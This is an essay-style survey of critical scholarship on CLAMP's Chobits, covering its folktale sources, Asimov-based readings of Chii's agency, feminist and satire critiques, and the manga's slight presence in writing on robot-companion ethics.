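In the folktale, a poor, good-hearted young man marries a maiden from heaven. He either traps her by stealing her feathered robe, or she comes to him because he deserves her. Either way, she usually returns to heaven. Versions of the tale reached Japan in the third or fourth century.

Hideki is poor, kind and new to the city. Chii turns up without warning, has powers no human has, and might not stay. Stephens and Bryce liken her floating dresses to the heavenly robe, because putting on the robe can make the bride forget her life as a human. Chii's switch is a closer match, since it would erase her memories of life with Hideki.

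Hideki knows the modern version of this plot from television and recites it to himself when he finds Chii. In it, a man takes home a cute girl who turns out to have special powers, falls madly in love with him and does the cooking. He leaves out the bride's departure, and he doesn't admit until the seventh volume that he can't assume Chii will always be around.

The folktale also helps to explain the manga's climax. Stephens and Bryce say Hideki undergoes a classic folktale test, in which the hero has to choose without knowing what is at stake. Their reading supports the chapter summaries in which he never learns what Chii's program would do to other persocoms. It also suggests why CLAMP would keep him ignorant. If he had known, he might have declared his love to save the persocoms, but Chii was looking for someone who loved her for herself.

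Stephens and Bryce think these futuristic stories defend traditional romance, in which a man and a woman are faithful to each other and love is placed above sex. They cite two explanations for this conservatism. Susan Napier sees a reaction against the growing power of women in Japan. Kumiko Sato connects the motherly female cyborg who rescues a weak hero with a postwar belief that Japan is unique in blending tradition with technology. Stephens and Bryce accept that the pattern exists but think manga such as *Chobits* had begun to question and make fun of it. They also believe *Chobits* offers its male readers a more considerate way of relating to girls. The manga may well encourage this, but they do not show that it changed how any reader behaved.

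### Chii and the laws of robotics

Stephens and Bryce base their argument about Chii's status on Asimov's laws. Under those laws she would have to obey the peep-show manager and could not hurt Kojima, but she resists the manager and knocks Kojima unconscious. They argue that the laws exist to keep humans above robots, so breaking them is a step towards human status. They ask why a being who acts as humans do and makes her own decisions is not human.

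One difficulty is that Mihara never gave persocoms the laws, as Stephens and Bryce point out, so Chii cannot rebel against them. Harming a human does not by itself raise our opinion of a machine, since a car that runs somebody over does that too.

Chii may be obeying her design when she resists. She was built to look for one particular person, and she tells Kojima she is refusing him because he is not "the person just for me". Freya also does most of the fighting. The two attacks are therefore better evidence of Mihara's design and Freya's wishes than of Chii's own will.

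Zima, whom they also mention, is a better example for their argument. He has orders to stop Chii's program, understands them, and decides not to carry them out. That is real disobedience, though a sceptic could still attribute it to some other part of his programming.

Freya's denial that Chobits have feelings does not refute the claim that Chii makes her own decisions, because a machine might decide things without feeling anything. But Stephens and Bryce also treat the capacity for love as so central to being human that a human who cannot love lacks humanity. By that standard, Chii lacks it too if Freya is right. They open their article with the speech about how something with emotions would count as alive, but they assume that Chii feels joy, sorrow and love, and do not answer Freya's claim that no such machine exists.

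They may be right about her, since the manga leaves the matter open. But their reading fits the anime much better, where the Chobits do have feelings. Their account of the ending, in which persocoms in general become free to look for love, also seems closer to the anime than to the manga they are discussing.

In a note, they report a worry that the manga artist Nariko Enomoto raised about *Video Girl Ai*: if an artificial girl becomes human because a man loves her, what does that make a woman whom no man loves? The worry applies less to the *Chobits* manga, where Hideki's love does not change what Chii is, than to the anime, where no persocom can feel until one man loves Chii.

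### Women with the difficult parts removed

Garrity is less forgiving of the traditional romance. She thinks persocoms appeal to men because a relationship with one is much easier than a relationship with a woman. The first page of the English translation advertises persocoms as "Beautiful, obedient…fully functional." Elsewhere, the man has power and responsibility in the relationship, while the persocom depends on him and trusts him. Garrity recognises this as a very old idea of how husbands and wives should live. She concludes that persocoms are perfect women because they lack what makes real women imperfect servants, namely their humanity.

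The couples that CLAMP leave out support Garrity's argument. Ueda speaks warmly of the many types of couples in a world with persocoms, but the accompanying pictures mostly show men with devoted female machines. Zima, the one important male persocom, loves another persocom rather than a human woman. There are no gay couples either, although CLAMP had included gay romance in *Cardcaptor Sakura*. Garrity speculates that a woman in charge of a submissive male persocom would have upset the fantasy, and that a same-sex couple would have suggested too much equality.

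Her description fits persocoms in general better than it fits Chii, who is a poor servant. Garrity notes that Hideki does the housework while Chii goes out to work.

Harper concentrates on Chii, mostly in the anime, and begins with how the camera shows her. Film theorist Laura Mulvey used "male gaze" for the convention by which men in films look and women are looked at, often as a series of body parts. Much of *Chobits* is Chii's story, but Harper finds that viewers mainly see her through Hideki's eyes. The story condemns the peep-show manager and Kojima when they treat her as an object, but at other times the animators do much the same for the viewer's pleasure, and no character objects.

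Harper also argues that the story infantilises Chii. She wakes up knowing nothing, and nearly everything she learns comes from Hideki. However kind he is, he stands in for a viewer who would like to raise a girlfriend who has no opinions of her own and nobody else to depend on.

The aftermath of the kidnapping illustrates Harper's complaint well. Readers learn a lot about Chii's programming from the attack but very little about how it affected her. Hideki is angry with Kojima, but Kojima's skill with computers soon earns him a place among Hideki's friends, with little mention of whether Chii wants him there.

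Harper also notices that the persocoms sacrifice much more for the humans than the humans do for them. Ueda's wife dies saving him, Yuzuki risks her data for Minoru, and Freya breaks down over Mihara. The exception among the humans is Hideki, who accepts that he may never have sex with Chii.

Even so, Harper does not see Chii only as a victim. Chii looks for work, reads, asks what love is and chooses whom to love. Harper sees her growing out of the servant's role into a more equal one, and takes the ending as support for this reading because Chii finds a love that does not depend on sex.

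Other critics dislike the ending for the same reason. Garrity reports that Dirk Deppey, in *The Comics Journal* in 2005, called *Chobits* "a flight from adolescence". He thought it returned to a young girl's idea of love, in which the man is always dependable and couples only hold hands. He did not believe any growing boy would want that. Garrity agrees that the romance is immature. She thinks Chii never develops beyond a very sheltered child and Hideki sinks to her level, so the last chapter shows two friends at a slumber party.

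Garrity disagrees with Deppey about boys, arguing that they can be as nervous about sex as girls are. *Chobits* also came out as male fans were taking up *moe*, an intense, protective devotion to cute fictional girls that they insist is not mainly about sex. She calls the manga an eight-volume dramatisation of that attitude.

Giving up sex for someone is not childish, and many adults do it when a partner falls ill. Harper's more generous view is reasonable if Chii has grown up mentally by the end. If she is still a child, Hideki's abstinence is the least anyone should expect of him, and the romance itself needs defending. Chii holds down a job and knows whom she loves, but she shows no sign of understanding what she and Hideki are giving up, so the manga does not clearly support Harper.

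### Is it a satire?

Stockmeier defends CLAMP against much of this criticism, arguing that they built a typical male fantasy in order to take it apart. In a "harem" romance, several attractive women compete for an unremarkable man. In many visual novels (story games with dialogue and choices), the player can win whichever woman he likes by choosing correctly. *Chobits* starts this way, with Hideki imagining a future with nearly every woman he meets.

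Then the women turn out to have lives of their own, and none of them is in love with Hideki. He expected sex from this kind of story and finally has to do without it. Stockmeier thinks the lesson is that Hideki is not special, and credits him for being pleased when the others find happiness without him.

Stephens and Bryce describe a scene that helps this defence. Hideki is looking for *Persocoms for Dummies*, his manual for operating Chii, when he finds her absorbed in one of his pornographic magazines, imitating the models. She seems to be treating it as a manual for being a woman. Stephens and Bryce read the scene as satire on pornography in manga, and it does work as satire. But CLAMP drew Chii in those poses for a young men's magazine, whose readers could enjoy the drawings and ignore the joke.

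Stockmeier raises objections himself. Besides making the legend of the Chobits true, the anime adds whole episodes about underwear and a trip to the beach. An official *Chobits* visual novel also lets the player pursue the other women, and this is the kind of game he thinks the manga mocks. He does not know how far CLAMP were involved in the anime or the visual novel, and he does not say that satire was their aim. CLAMP certainly knew which conventions they were using, but they could have used them without meaning to attack them.

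According to SF Encyclopedia's entry on the anime, viewers can infer criticism of male fantasies, but the series doesn't state it openly. The entry compares the series to a version of *The Stepford Wives* that is lenient toward the husbands. In that 1974 film, men replace their wives with obedient robots and are clearly the villains. In *Chobits*, Shimizu's husband neglects her, but he is a minor character. Hideki, who wanted a persocom partly for pornography, turns out to be a thoroughly nice man and ends up with Chi.

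The satire works, but its target is narrower than Stockmeier suggests. It mocks a man who expects every woman to be available to him. It criticizes much less the wish for one beautiful girl who adores him from the moment he switches her on, because Hideki gets such a girl and keeps her. Garrity concludes that *Chobits* chooses "to have its cheesecake and eat it too".

### Masters and slaves in the anime

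Daly (2019) describes persocoms as slaves in *Everything feels like the future but us*, a master's thesis on four anime series. Daly finds that the masters in these series are nearly always men and the machines nearly always young women, contrary to some theorists' hope that blurring the line between humans and machines would weaken older hierarchies, including those of gender.

In *Chobits*, Hideki picks Chii out of the rubbish, names her and teaches her to speak, so even the words she thinks with come from her owner. Daly adds some more speculative symbolism, such as that Chii's ears resemble those of a cow in the opening scene and that *chi* can mean "blood" in Japanese. The thesis also mixes up Freya and Elda in its plot summary. Neither the symbolism nor the mistake matters much to the main argument, which is about who owns whom.

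Daly's thesis is most persuasive about the anime's ending, in which persocoms gain the ability to feel but remain property. Daly concludes that giving them emotions changes nothing unless society also changes. That conclusion is a serious problem for Stephens and Bryce, who treat the capacity for love as the way to gain human standing.

Daly is less fair to the human women. The thesis attributes Yumi's and Shimizu's hostility towards persocoms partly to internalised misogyny, on the grounds that both women rank love for a machine below love for a woman. That might be true of Yumi, who fears comparison with Ueda's dead wife. But Shimizu's husband shut her out of her own home, which she could resent without being prejudiced against persocoms.

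In the thesis, Daly also disagrees with Thomas LaMarre, who discusses *Chobits* in *The Anime Machine*. Daly describes LaMarre's approach as psychoanalytic and his conclusions as more positive. Daly argues that the androids only show where the boundaries of humanity lie and do not explore them.

### Writers on robot companions

Few writers on the ethics of robot companions mention *Chobits*. The clearest academic citation is in a psychology paper, *Otakuism and the Appeal of Sex Robots* (Appel, Marker and Mara, 2019), which describes it in a single sentence as a famous love story between a humanoid robot and its owner. Appel, Marker and Mara use it as an example of the stories that anime and manga fans already know. They expected this familiarity to make sex robots seem less eerie and more attractive to fans.

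To test the idea, Appel and colleagues recruited 261 people in the United States online and gave each a short description of a sex robot, a nursing robot or genetically modified food. Keener fans found the sex robot more appealing, but they also felt more warmly about the nursing robot and the modified food, so they may simply like new technology. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that stories such as *Chobits* make people want robot lovers in particular. It also can't show the effect of *Chobits* itself, because it measured fandom with three general statements, such as "I like reading manga".

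One book, listed by an online bookshop as *Chobits: A Love Story of Humanoid Computers*, makes much fuller use of the manga, treating it as the starting point of an argument and not just an example. According to the shop's description, the book classifies the kinds of intimacy between humans and machines in CLAMP's story, then asks what love and marriage mean and whether increasingly humanlike machines should have rights.

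Other writers on the same questions choose different stories. Sullins never mentions *Chobits*, but he discusses another Japanese work, Shohei Imamura's film *The Pornographers* (1966). Its hero tries to build the perfect robotic woman, cuts himself off from everyone and ends up drifting out to sea with the robot in pieces. *The State of AI Ethics Report* of January 2021 illustrates Japan's taste for robot love interests with *Absolute Boyfriend*, *Cyborg She* and *Ando Lloyd*. *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*, a 2020 research review, covers 98 publications. Only 8 of them deal with art and media, and the examples it describes from these include *Ex Machina*, *Her* and *Westworld*.

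The most surprising omission of *Chobits* is in Reina Saijo's 2013 Japanese paper on the ethics of robot lovers. Saijo asks separately whether people can love robots and whether robots can love people, and *Chobits* divides the questions in much the same way. The paper also covers the fear that affection for a robot is a sham, the danger of becoming dependent on one, and designers' power to impose their own idea of love on users. Its examples are Pygmalion, the sculptor in Greek myth who fell in love with his statue, and *LovePlus*, a 2009 dating game for a handheld console.

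In 2010 a travel company sold a tour based on *LovePlus*, and the hotel rooms reportedly had bedding laid out for two. This is a sensible reason to prefer the game as an example, because the tour was sold to real people attached to a fictional girlfriend, whereas Hideki is a character CLAMP invented. Sullins likewise urges readers to distinguish fictional robots from those that engineers are likely to build soon.

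Companion chatbots have since made the subject much more familiar, but clear citations of *Chobits* from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Writers on robot ethics who use it as a warning are also hard to find, even though CLAMP included a warning in Hibiya's picture books.
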